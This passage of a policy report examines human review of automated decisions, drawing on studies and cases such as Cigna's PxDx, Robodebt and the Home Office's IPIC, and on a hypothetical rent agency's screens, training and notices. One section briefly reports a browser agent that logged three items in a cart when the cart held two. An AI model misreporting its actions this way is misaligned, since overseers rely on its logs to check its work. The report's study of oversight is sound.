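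The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested how professionals respond to graded recommendations (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers against the clock and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. It then trained software to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

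Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to in each of 12 pairs of these applicants, and earned more if they chose well. About a third had no software. The rest saw the two applicants side by side, with plus and minus signs next to each characteristic and an overall grade at the bottom. The researchers told them which version they were using, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

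The professionals followed the software in 55% of cases, as Gaudeul and colleagues put it in a conference abstract, whether or not it was biased. A coin would have matched it in 50%. Most of them would have earned more by following it every time. (The researchers trained and checked the software on the same 528 applicants, so its advice was probably better than an employer could expect from a real product.)

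Even so, the software changed whom they chose. Professionals without it favoured women, those with the fair version favoured neither sex, and those with the generic version favoured men. The generic version also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. A manager who saw an override rate of nearly half would think the staff independent, and would not notice that the software's bias was affecting their decisions.

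A risk score had much better results in a field trial of child protection in a US county. Teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They have a few minutes for each family and can investigate only about 30% of the reports. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, gave the teams access to the score in a random subset of 4,681 cases. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. Teams did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they looked at it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

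Children in the cases with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall or picking the children with the highest scores. The score summed up a family's history, which the teams would otherwise have had to piece together from old records. Their meeting notes suggest that this helped them choose by leaving more of the discussion for new information, such as a change in the household. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases.

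Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They relied on simulation for this estimate because the county could not legally or practically let software decide by itself. They also report signs of smaller gaps in harm between groups of children, but those estimates are not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

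The two studies differ in almost everything besides how the software's advice was displayed, so they don't show that a number from 1 to 20 works better than plus and minus signs. The professionals in the European experiment saw only facts that the software could also use, so when they overrode it they had little to add except their own preferences. The social workers had the caller's allegation, the family's circumstances and each other's opinions. A caseworker's position is closer to that of the social workers if the caseworker has the woman's payslips, and closer to that of the professionals if the caseworker sees only the payroll figures that the software used.

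### What explanations do to reviewers

An explanation should let a reviewer see where the software went wrong, but he has to examine each one critically. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people rarely do this and instead form a general opinion of whether the software is any good. They may count the mere presence of an explanation in its favour. Every suggestion in the meal experiment came with reasons, yet when people saw the suggestions straight away, they still followed 64% of the wrong ones.

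An explanation can also be accurate but unhelpful. "Refused because monthly pay is above the limit" correctly states why the software refused the rent claim, but the caseworker needs to know that the software mistook a single payment for a regular wage. A screen that listed such assumptions might prompt him to check this one.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display of roughly this kind in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They studied an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser while the user does something else. Like many such agents, it lists its steps, with summaries along the way, so that the user can check its work. In a first study, 12 employees of a technology company used this list on several tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer.

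The researchers then showed finished tasks in three new formats to another 12 people. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the most with a summary organized around the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. Reviewers using the rent agency's software could easily make the same mistake, since comparing declared income with payroll records is a sensible procedure.

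The third study, again with 12 people, tested a display the researchers had built to spell out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The differences below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large. People found errors faster with the new display (by 0.65), but their accuracy barely improved (by 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (by 0.85).

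None of these figures is precise, because so few people took part. If the pattern holds, though, a clearer screen can leave an agency slightly worse off in one way, because a caseworker who is sure of a wrong refusal is less likely to ask a senior officer about it. An agency that tests a new screen should therefore measure how many errors people find, as well as how quickly they work and how confident they feel.

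Explanations of a system as a whole, covering the data it learned from and its known weaknesses, have also had mixed results. Ziadeh and Knoche think the results depend on the type of material. When software makes a prediction from a table of figures, reviewers can't easily tell how the figures led to the prediction, and a general account of the system can help them decide how far to trust it. When the material is text or images, reviewers can examine it themselves, and the explanation mostly adds to their work.

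### Putting the evidence one click away

A reviewer who can check a claim against the original document has less need to trust the software's account of it. One user asked a browser agent to order a pizza. The agent logged that it had put three items in the cart, and the user believed the log, but the cart on the shop's website contained two.

The best evidence for giving reviewers quick access to the documents comes from debt cases in Los Angeles. When a company that buys old debts sues someone who doesn't respond, it can ask the court for a default judgment, a win without a contest. Only 6% of the people sued over debts in that court respond, so court staff are usually the only check on the claim. They have an average of four minutes to check a file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human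 Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Errors that should have reduced the amount affected 10%, and 32% needed corrections before the court could properly grant judgment.

The researchers built an assistant with the help of the court's judges and attorneys. For each requirement it works in this order:

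1. It searches the file for quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
2. It verifies them against the file.
3. It writes a recommendation from them, with citations.
4. It highlights the cited passages in the original document, where the reviewer can read them in context.

A language model makes more unsupported claims when it writes its answer first and looks for support afterwards. The researchers preferred citations to free-form explanations because earlier studies had found that such explanations make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and that the reasons a model gives may not reflect how it reached its answer.

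In a controlled study of 66 law students, those using the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. The gains were largest on requirements that involve a long search through the file, where students made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time. The students had more time and resources than court staff do, so the researchers regard the test as conservative. A court attorney with four minutes might gain more from the search, but might also skip the checks that the citations allow.

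The experiment compared the whole assistant with no assistant, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the citations. Students might have done nearly as well with recommendations without citations. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that helps a little here, in which Nielsen and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints to read with AI help. Highlighting passages in the original text cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, whereas summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This fits the idea that reviewers benefit from being taken to the right page, though it concerns speed more than catching mistakes.

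Highlighting carries the risk that the reviewer reads only what the software has marked. Ziadeh and Knoche report that this happens when people tire of searching through text or images, and they recommend telling reviewers what the software is likely to miss. In the rent claim, a link to the payroll record would confirm the refusal, because the record shows the large payment. But the word "arrears" is on the payslip, which the software never used. The agency's screen should therefore also link to the documents the software didn't use, preferably next to the ones it did.

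### When accepting is easier than overriding

A screen can also influence a decision by requiring more work for one outcome than for the other. If confirming a refusal takes one click and overriding it takes a paragraph of justification, a tired caseworker with a slight doubt has a reason to confirm the refusal, even if he doesn't trust the software.

Privacy International, a campaign group, says the UK Home Office has built this imbalance into a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The tool applies rules to immigration records and recommends what officials should consider doing next in a person's case. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the ICO on 18 August 2025, challenges IPIC and a second tool that deals with electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly reports that the complaint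 refers to "design nudges" that encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

Privacy International concludes from documents the Home Office disclosed that officials have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. It also says that they can change a rejection for longer than an acceptance. If so, an unsure official has two reasons to accept, since rejecting is more work and an acceptance becomes final sooner. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International say that in some of their clients' cases officials accepted recommendations without recording reasons.

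Before the complaint, the Home Office gave its own account of IPIC in a dispute over a freedom of information request. According to ICO's *Home Office* (2024), the department said that a member of staff considers every recommendation and can accept or reject it, with no targets for either. It also said that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool", was not trained on data and does no profiling. The department had withheld parts of the tool's rules to protect immigration controls, and ICO upheld that decision on 11 November 2024.

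These accounts are compatible, because officials can be free to reject a recommendation and have no target to meet, yet still find it easier to accept. The ICO's draft guidance requires more than the freedom to reject, so the main question is how carefully officials consider each case. Data on how often they reject a recommendation, and how often they accept one within seconds of opening it, would help answer that.

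It is reasonable to ask officials for their reasons when they override a recommendation. The professionals in the European experiment sometimes overrode the fair software in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred, and a manager could not detect this without a record of their reasons. The problem is that officials don't have to give a reason when they accept a recommendation. None of the experiments above varied only the effort of overriding, so the size of its effect is unknown, but requiring a reason for both choices would take little staff time. If the rent agency asked for a one-minute note on every decision, 10,000 refusals would take another 167 hours a month, or slightly more than one extra caseworker. To discourage stock phrases, the agency could ask for a fact in each note, such as which payslip the caseworker checked.

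### Whether reviewers really defer to machines

Much of the case for redesigning screens rests on the claim that people defer to machines. Ziadeh and Knoche found the evidence for this less consistent than people usually assume. Nine of the studies they collected found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine tested Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more gave experts a task unlike their real work. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. (These groups add up to ten, not nine, so the survey's count is slightly off.) All four studies that found no bias had experts doing realistic tasks.

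The meal experiment has the same weakness as the first group. Its workers earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, with a small bonus only for the top performer in each batch, so they had little reason to question a plausible suggestion. A doctor with a patient to treat would probably resist more. But the studies in the survey also differ in software and task difficulty, so expertise may not be the whole explanation. A caseworker with a backlog and a target may behave more like someone paid by the task than like a doctor in a study.

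Research on judges also offers little evidence of blind deference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that American judges frequently override risk scores, and that in one study the scores' influence on sentencing declined over time. In the first randomised field trial, the court followed the recommendation 70% of the time, and having it did not significantly change the court's errors about who would reoffend. Grimon and Mills point out that this trial covered only one judge. Judges are also unusually independent, and a junior official may find it harder to disagree with a system his employer has bought.

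A reviewer who overrides often may still be a poor one. In the sentencing study, judges who departed from the recommendation tended to give longer sentences to black defendants. A study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe, found that some did better than the algorithm and others did worse. The better judges seemed to make good use of information the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances in the case reports. The worse ones were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misbehaviour on release. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would not correct that habit and could strengthen it.

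Reviewers ask for help in deciding when to disagree. When Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals from the European experiment, some asked for guidance on when to override, and some complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, heard something similar when they asked four groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check everything, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the kinds of answer that the AI tended to mark too generously, or concentrating on borderline marks.

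The rent agency could give its caseworkers that kind of help from records it already has. If they often overturn refusals based on a single month's pay, the screen can show a note about this next to the woman's claim, along with her earlier payslips. Faas and colleagues did not measure whether their participants' designs would help reviewers catch more errors, and the browser-agent studies are a reason to test a design before relying on it. The agency could run the old and new screens side by side for a month, with the same seeded cases in both queues.

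## Giving reviewers training, time and authority

A well-designed screen can show the caseworker the woman's payslip. To correct the refusal, he also has to know that the software wrongly counts arrears as regular pay, have enough time to read the payslip, and be free to grant the claim without getting into trouble.

ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, asks organisations to give reviewers "adequate training" and "a manageable caseload", and to make them independent enough to influence senior managers. It doesn't specify how much training is adequate or how many cases are manageable, so each organisation has to work that out.

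### What a reviewer has to know

The caseworker needs to know what the software predicts, what its score means, which data it lacks, where it tends to go wrong and what he may change, but not how to build it.

The EDPS adds that reviewers should learn in training which kind of mistake matters more. A customer may be annoyed when a bank wrongly flags a payment as fraud, but a patient may die if a hospital misses a breast cancer. At the rent agency, someone can lose her home because of a wrong refusal, whereas a wrong approval costs money that the agency may be able to recover. Reviewers also need criteria for a good decision when there is no clear right answer.

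Reviewers without this knowledge may follow the software because they don't know how else to use it. Judges in the Basque Country use EPV-R, a tool originally designed for the police, to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its output and were unsure how to use the scores. In some cases they followed its recommendations without examining them.

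### A sample competence test

The rent agency could test its caseworkers in two parts. The first part asks five questions about a single file.

| Knowledge tested | Question | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| What the software predicts | The screen says "Refuse". What has the software worked out? | That monthly pay seems to be above the limit. It has not considered whether the claimant can afford her rent. |
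| What data it lacks | Which documents in this file did the software not use? | The payslips and the claimant's letter |
| Where it goes wrong | Pay was £3,900 in June and £1,300 in every other month. What do you check first? | Whether June includes arrears, a bonus or a second pay date |
| What the score means | Last quarter, 85 of every 100 refusals scored about 0.94 were right. How many of the next 100 do you expect to be wrong? | About 15, although the score suggests 6 |
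| What the reviewer may change | The payslip proves the arrears, but the payroll record is still misleading. What can you do today? | Grant the claim, record which payslip you relied on and report the fault |

A caseworker should have to answer all five questions correctly. If he thinks he must wait for the employer to correct the payroll record, he will uphold the refusal even if he reads the payslip carefully.

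In the second part, he decides 20 complete files from past months, for which senior officers have already established the right answer. Ten are wrong refusals, each with a different fault, and ten are correct. He doesn't know how many are wrong. The agency shouldn't copy the real error rate of 5%, because the test would then contain only one wrong refusal.

Caseworkers need separate marks for wrong and right refusals, because a single overall mark would hide which kind of mistake they make. A reasonable pass standard would be to correct at least eight of the ten wrong refusals and uphold at least nine of the ten right ones. Someone who upheld everything or granted everything would fail, and someone who tossed a coin for each file would pass about once in 1,700 attempts.

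The test is less good at telling a passable caseworker from a good one. A caseworker who normally catches 90% of errors would catch at least eight of the ten wrong refusals about 93% of the time, but one who normally catches only 60% would also do so about 17% of the time. Using more files would separate them better, but 20 files at 15 minutes each already take five hours.

A caseworker who fails should practise on the kinds of error he missed and then retake the test with 20 new files, since the old ones would test his memory. Everyone should retake it after, say, six months, and whenever the agency changes the software. People read more carefully in a test than in an ordinary week, so a pass shows only that a caseworker can find the errors. The agency needs seeded cases to measure how often he finds them in his normal work.

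A list of who attended training doesn't show who understood it, though many organisations would find attendance easier to record than understanding. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, which teaches every cadet something about AI. Only 33 of them (14%) correctly answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI. The questions were hard, but all 236 cadets would have counted as trained on an attendance list.

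Asking caseworkers how confident they feel is no better. In the browser-agent study described earlier, people who missed an error became more confident with the new display. A caseworker who doesn't know that the software confuses arrears with wages has no reason to feel unsure.

### Whether training reduces automation bias

The EDPS recommends showing trainees a sample of cases in which the software was wrong and telling them how to respond to the most common faults. It says research has shown that direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias, citing *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a 2008 paper by Bahner and colleagues. The EDPS does not say how large the reduction was or whether it lasted, so an agency cannot tell from this recommendation how often to repeat the training.

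Some indirect evidence also supports the method. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. A caseworker who reads a random selection of the rent agency's refusals sees 19 correct ones for every wrong one, so he has little chance to learn what a wrong one looks like. Practice files with many errors would give him that chance.

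General lessons about AI seem less promising. In the analysis of the cadets and a comparison group, knowing more about AI made no significant difference to whether people followed wrong advice. In an earlier survey of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that the relation between experience of AI and automation bias resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. Neither survey tested the effect of lessons, but the results are a reason for an agency to use spare training time on refused claims before teaching how neural networks work.

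The comparison itself was more encouraging about military education. Kahn and colleagues gave the cadets up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

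In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as thoroughly tested as for one described as still in testing, while the public changed theirs about equally often for both.

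The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice at similar rates, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures probably overstate how often people rejected correct advice. The cadet rate is based on 516 trials, which is about the number of all easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them). Those trials seem to include ones in which the cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change.

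These results are only suggestive about training, because nobody assigned it at random. Cadets choose a military career, and more of them were men and studied science or engineering. They took the survey in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in results remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but other differences between the groups could still explain it. Each person took part only once, so the study did not test whether any benefit lasts.

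An agency cannot assume that experienced staff will catch a system's mistakes. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

A large agency could test whether practising on failed cases helps its own caseworkers. It would choose half of them at random to practise first, give everyone the same test, and repeat the test six months later before training the rest. A team of four is too small for this. If two trained caseworkers corrected 16 of their 20 wrong refusals and two untrained ones corrected 12 of theirs, the difference could easily be luck, so small agencies would have to pool their results.

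### How many cases a reviewer can read

In the running example, the agency sends caseworkers its 2,000 least certain refusals each month and a random sample of 200 others. Suppose it has four caseworkers, each with 140 hours a month for this work:

4 × 140 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 2,200 cases = 15.3 minutes a case

The average time per file has to cover everything, including writing the note that explains the decision. If one caseworker is on leave, the average falls to 11.5 minutes. If all four are at work but one file in ten takes 45 minutes, perhaps because someone has to phone an employer, about 12 minutes are left for each of the other files.

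Whether 15 minutes is enough depends on the task. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a picture shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows a driving offence. It also cites a 2017 paper in which Cummings found that time pressure can worsen automation bias. The agency could time its best caseworkers on the competence test and set the caseload from their times. If reviewers don't have enough hours for 2,200 files, it is better to review fewer of them properly and admit that the rest are automated decisions.

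Regulators have started to calculate how long reviewers spend on each case. X, formerly Twitter, sells subscriptions that come with a blue checkmark, which used to mean that the company had confirmed who was behind an account. The European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act, partly because of the checkmark. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Commission calculated that human checks of checkmark applications took an average of 53 to 79 seconds per account, and found this too short to verify anyone's identity.

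The Commission has not published the decision, and Fabbri worked from a copy that a committee of the US House of Representatives released. X, its parent companies and Elon Musk filed three court cases against the fine on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. X's staff were checking identities rather than refusals, but an agency should expect a regulator to divide its reviewers' hours by their cases in the same way.

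### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The most extreme reported figure comes from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". For each test or treatment, the system has a list of the illnesses for which Cigna considers it appropriate. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the system sends the claim to one of the company's doctors for refusal.

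According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One of these former employees, a doctor, said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

| Who checks | What they check | Time per case | Cases per hour |
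|---|---|---|---|
| Rent agency's caseworkers (hypothetical) | A refused claim | 15 minutes | 4 |
| Los Angeles court staff | A debt file of about 55 pages | 4 minutes | 15 |
| X | An application for a checkmark | 53 to 79 seconds | 46 to 68 |
| Cigna's doctors, as reported | A claim that failed the code match | 1.2 seconds | 3,000 |

Reviewing 300,000 refusals takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At the rent agency's 15 minutes each, it would take 75,000 hours, or two months' work for about 270 doctors.

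Cigna had a financial reason not to spend that time. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical refusal, checked by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small claims without question. Cigna added a nerve test to the PxDx list after estimating in 2014 that this would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a refusal. A proper review of each claim would probably have cost more than that, so the saving depended on the doctors not reading the files.

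Cigna disputes much of this. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Cigna (2023) said in a July press release that PxDx speeds up payments to clinicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. The company told Fierce Healthcare that PxDx refusals are about 1% of its claims (*Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm to reject claims*). It also stressed that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it.

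On its page about PxDx, Cigna describes the system as "simple sorting technology" that involves no algorithms or AI. It says PxDx is largely based on processes used by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and that medical directors review claims whose codes don't match.

What the doctors did with PxDx's output matters more than whether PxDx counts as an algorithm. If a refusal depends only on two codes, a doctor has little to add, and 1.2 seconds may be long enough. But Cigna refused at least some of these claims as not medically necessary, and medical necessity depends on the patient. It refused to pay for one man's $350 blood test, which had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. An independent doctor who later read his records found the test justified. According to ProPublica, Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but not claims on medical grounds.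 If the reported times are right, Cigna's doctors can't have considered any patient's records, and their signatures added no meaningful human involvement.

No court has yet decided whether they did. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) they accuse it of refusing thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". At the end of March 2025, a federal judge let them continue with their claims for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in the interests of the plan's members, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but allowed them to rewrite those claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025).

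The judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had refused them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A patient can't easily tell how an insurer reviewed a claim.

By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the lawyers were sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Under the timetable proposed in August, the two sides would argue about that request until March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November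 2027.

### Targets and blame

Reviewers who have enough time may still hurry if their employer rewards speed. ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, and that one director had denied 121,000 claims in two months.

Targets also undermined review in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019. Its software compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and produced debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, had the power to override the software and, in theory, understood it well enough to do so. But the EDPS says many processed the notices without proper review, because internal policies and performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

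Other targets limit disagreement directly. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used software to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient would need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. An employee who thought a patient needed another week could rarely act on that judgement without missing the target.

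A milder target could also do harm at the rent agency in the running example, where about 305 of the 2,200 refusals that caseworkers read are wrong. If a manager asked the team to keep overrides below 5%, caseworkers could change at most 110 refusals, and at least 195 wrong ones would stand. If the manager instead demanded overrides in 20% of cases to prove that the team was independent, caseworkers would have to grant 440 claims, at least 135 of them wrongly. The agency should have a senior officer recheck a random sample of each caseworker's decisions, including upheld refusals, instead of setting a target for overrides.

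Fear of blame can discourage reviewers from overriding the software even when they have no target. The EDPS says they may hesitate because of what could happen to them if the software later turns out to have been right. At the rent agency, one kind of mistake is also easier to discover than the other. An auditor may find a wrongly granted claim with the caseworker's name on it, but probably nobody will discover a wrongly upheld refusal unless the woman appeals, and the caseworker can say his decision matched the software's.

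That excuse may not protect him for long. As Green warns, he may end up taking the blame for the software's failure. Madeleine Elish, whose work the EDPS cites, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. The EDPS recommends that organisations look for the cause in the design, the workload and the procedures before looking for someone to punish. If a caseworker missed the arrears at the end of a day with 60 files, the mistake is mainly evidence that the workload was too heavy.

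Reviewers also notice what their employer wants. In the European hiring and lending experiment described earlier, the professionals tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. If an agency complains every month about its spending on rent support, its caseworkers may uphold refusals without being told to.

### When reviewers can't change the result

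The ICO's toolkit says that job descriptions and reporting lines should reflect the reviewer's independence. In practice, the person responsible for the backlog or the budget should not be able to forbid an override. The ICO also wants a way to re-review decisions if a reviewer makes serious mistakes. This safeguard gives managers less reason to require advance approval for every override.

Poland's public employment service shows what can happen when reviewers have only formal authority. Between 2014 and 2019, it used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on data such as their age, education and work history. The category determined how much help they received. Advisers at local job centres met them and could officially change their category.

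In practice, the reviewers could not intervene meaningfully, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor. They had too many clients, too little training, and no clear guidelines on when or how to override the algorithm. The way it presented its results also made it hard to judge whether a category suited a particular person. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

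The EDPS doesn't say how often advisers changed a category, but they probably rarely did under these conditions. It is also impossible to tell which condition did the most harm. Where a manager had banned overrides, though, better training and a shorter queue would not have changed the results. An adviser who spent an hour on a file and found that the algorithm had misjudged someone's work history would still have had to leave that person in the wrong category.

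## Writing a rejection notice that people can act on

Of the 500 people the rent agency wrongly refuses each month, 300 never appeal. Some of them don't realise that the agency has made a mistake, and the rejection notice may be their only chance to find out. A reader should be able to do five things with it:

1. see that the agency has made a decision;
2. know what the decision changes for her;
3. identify the facts that led to it;
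4. spot an error in those facts or in how the agency used them;
5. know how to appeal, and by what date.

Helping her spot an error is the hardest of these, because the agency doesn't know which of its refusals are wrong.

### What the notice should contain

The rent agency's general privacy notice might explain that it compares declared income with payroll records, but the woman wouldn't learn from it that the agency thinks she earns £3,900 a month. She needs specific information about the decision made about her, which the ICO's draft guidance requires to help her decide whether to challenge the refusal.

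The notice should open with the decision and its date, then state its effect. For the rent claim, the effect is how much help the claimant will get and whether her other benefits change.

Next, the notice should give the facts behind the decision. In the ICO's example of a refused loan, the applicant might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The period is easy to leave out, but it matters in the rent claim because the software relied on a single month. The agency should then explain how those facts led to a refusal. To do this, it needs a record of the main steps in the decision, which the ICO also recommends.

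The last part of the notice covers the appeal. The right to make representations includes supplying information that the organisation missed, so the notice should mention documents that could change the result.

The ICO argues that clear notices also save work, because people who get an unclear one may challenge a decision unnecessarily. At the rent agency, 800 of the 1,000 people who appeal each month were rightly refused. A clearer notice might persuade some of them not to appeal and prompt more of the 300 to do so.

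### One refusal, two notices

Suppose the income limit is £1,900 a month. The woman normally earns £1,300, but arrears raised her June pay to £3,900. A poor notice might read:

> **Re: Housing support application**
>
> You do not qualify for housing support because your income is above the limit. We assess applications using information from several sources, which may include automated processing. Our privacy notice has more details. You may qualify in future if your income falls. If you disagree with this decision, you can ask us to reconsider it before the deadline.

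The agency could send this instead:

> **We have refused your claim for help with your rent**
>
> We made this decision on 14 July. We will not pay anything towards your rent. Your other benefits stay the same.
>
> **Why we refused your claim**
>
> You can get this help if your regular pay is £1,900 a month or less. You told us that you earn £1,300 a month. Your employer's payroll records show that you received:
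>
> - April: £1,300
> - May: £1,300
> - June: £3,900
>
> We used your June pay as your regular monthly pay. We did not look at your payslips or your letter.
>
> Our software made this decision. No member of staff has checked it.
>
> **Is this right?**
>
> Tell us if any of these figures is wrong, or if your June pay included money that you don't get every month, such as back pay or a bonus.
>
> **How to appeal**
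>
> You can ask a member of staff to look at your claim again for free. Contact us by 14 August, by phone, online or by post, using the details at the top of this letter. A payslip for June would help, but you can send it later. We will reply within one month of getting your appeal.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| The refusal is in the heading | A reader could take "entitlement has not been established at this time" to mean that the agency is still deciding |
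| The notice gives the effect on her rent and other benefits | She can judge how urgent an appeal is |
| It lists three months' pay and where the figures came from | June stands out beside April and May |
| It states the limit and the assumption about June | The June figure is correct, so she has to learn how the agency used it |
| It names the documents the agency did not use | She knows that sending a payslip isn't a waste of time |
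| It mentions software and the lack of a human check | "May include automated processing" leaves her guessing whether anyone has read her file |
| It asks about back pay and bonuses | She may not connect a payment of arrears with the refusal |
| It leaves out the advice about a lower income | She already qualifies |
| It gives a date, ways to appeal and a time for the reply | She can't meet a "prescribed period" without knowing how long it is |

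The question about back pay works only because the agency knows that its software makes this mistake. The agency should also fix the software, or at least ask claimants about unusual payments before it refuses their claims. Until then, the question adds only one sentence to the notice. If a caseworker had reviewed the claim, the notice would need to describe what they checked instead of stating that nobody reviewed it.

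### Which explanation helps someone appeal

Organisations can explain a refusal in several ways. A *counterfactual* explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the decision.

| Explanation | What the agency might write | What the woman can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | Your income is too high. | Disagree, without knowing which figure to correct |
| Data used | Your June pay was £3,900. | Confirm the figure, and perhaps notice that June was unusual |
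| Rule applied | We treat your latest month's pay as your regular pay. The limit is £1,900. | See the mistaken assumption |
| Counterfactual | With regular pay of £1,900 or less, you would have qualified. | Notice that she already earns less than that |

The counterfactual works here because the decision depends only on income. If the software also considered household size, "With two children, you would have qualified" might be equally true, but it would give her no hint of the error.

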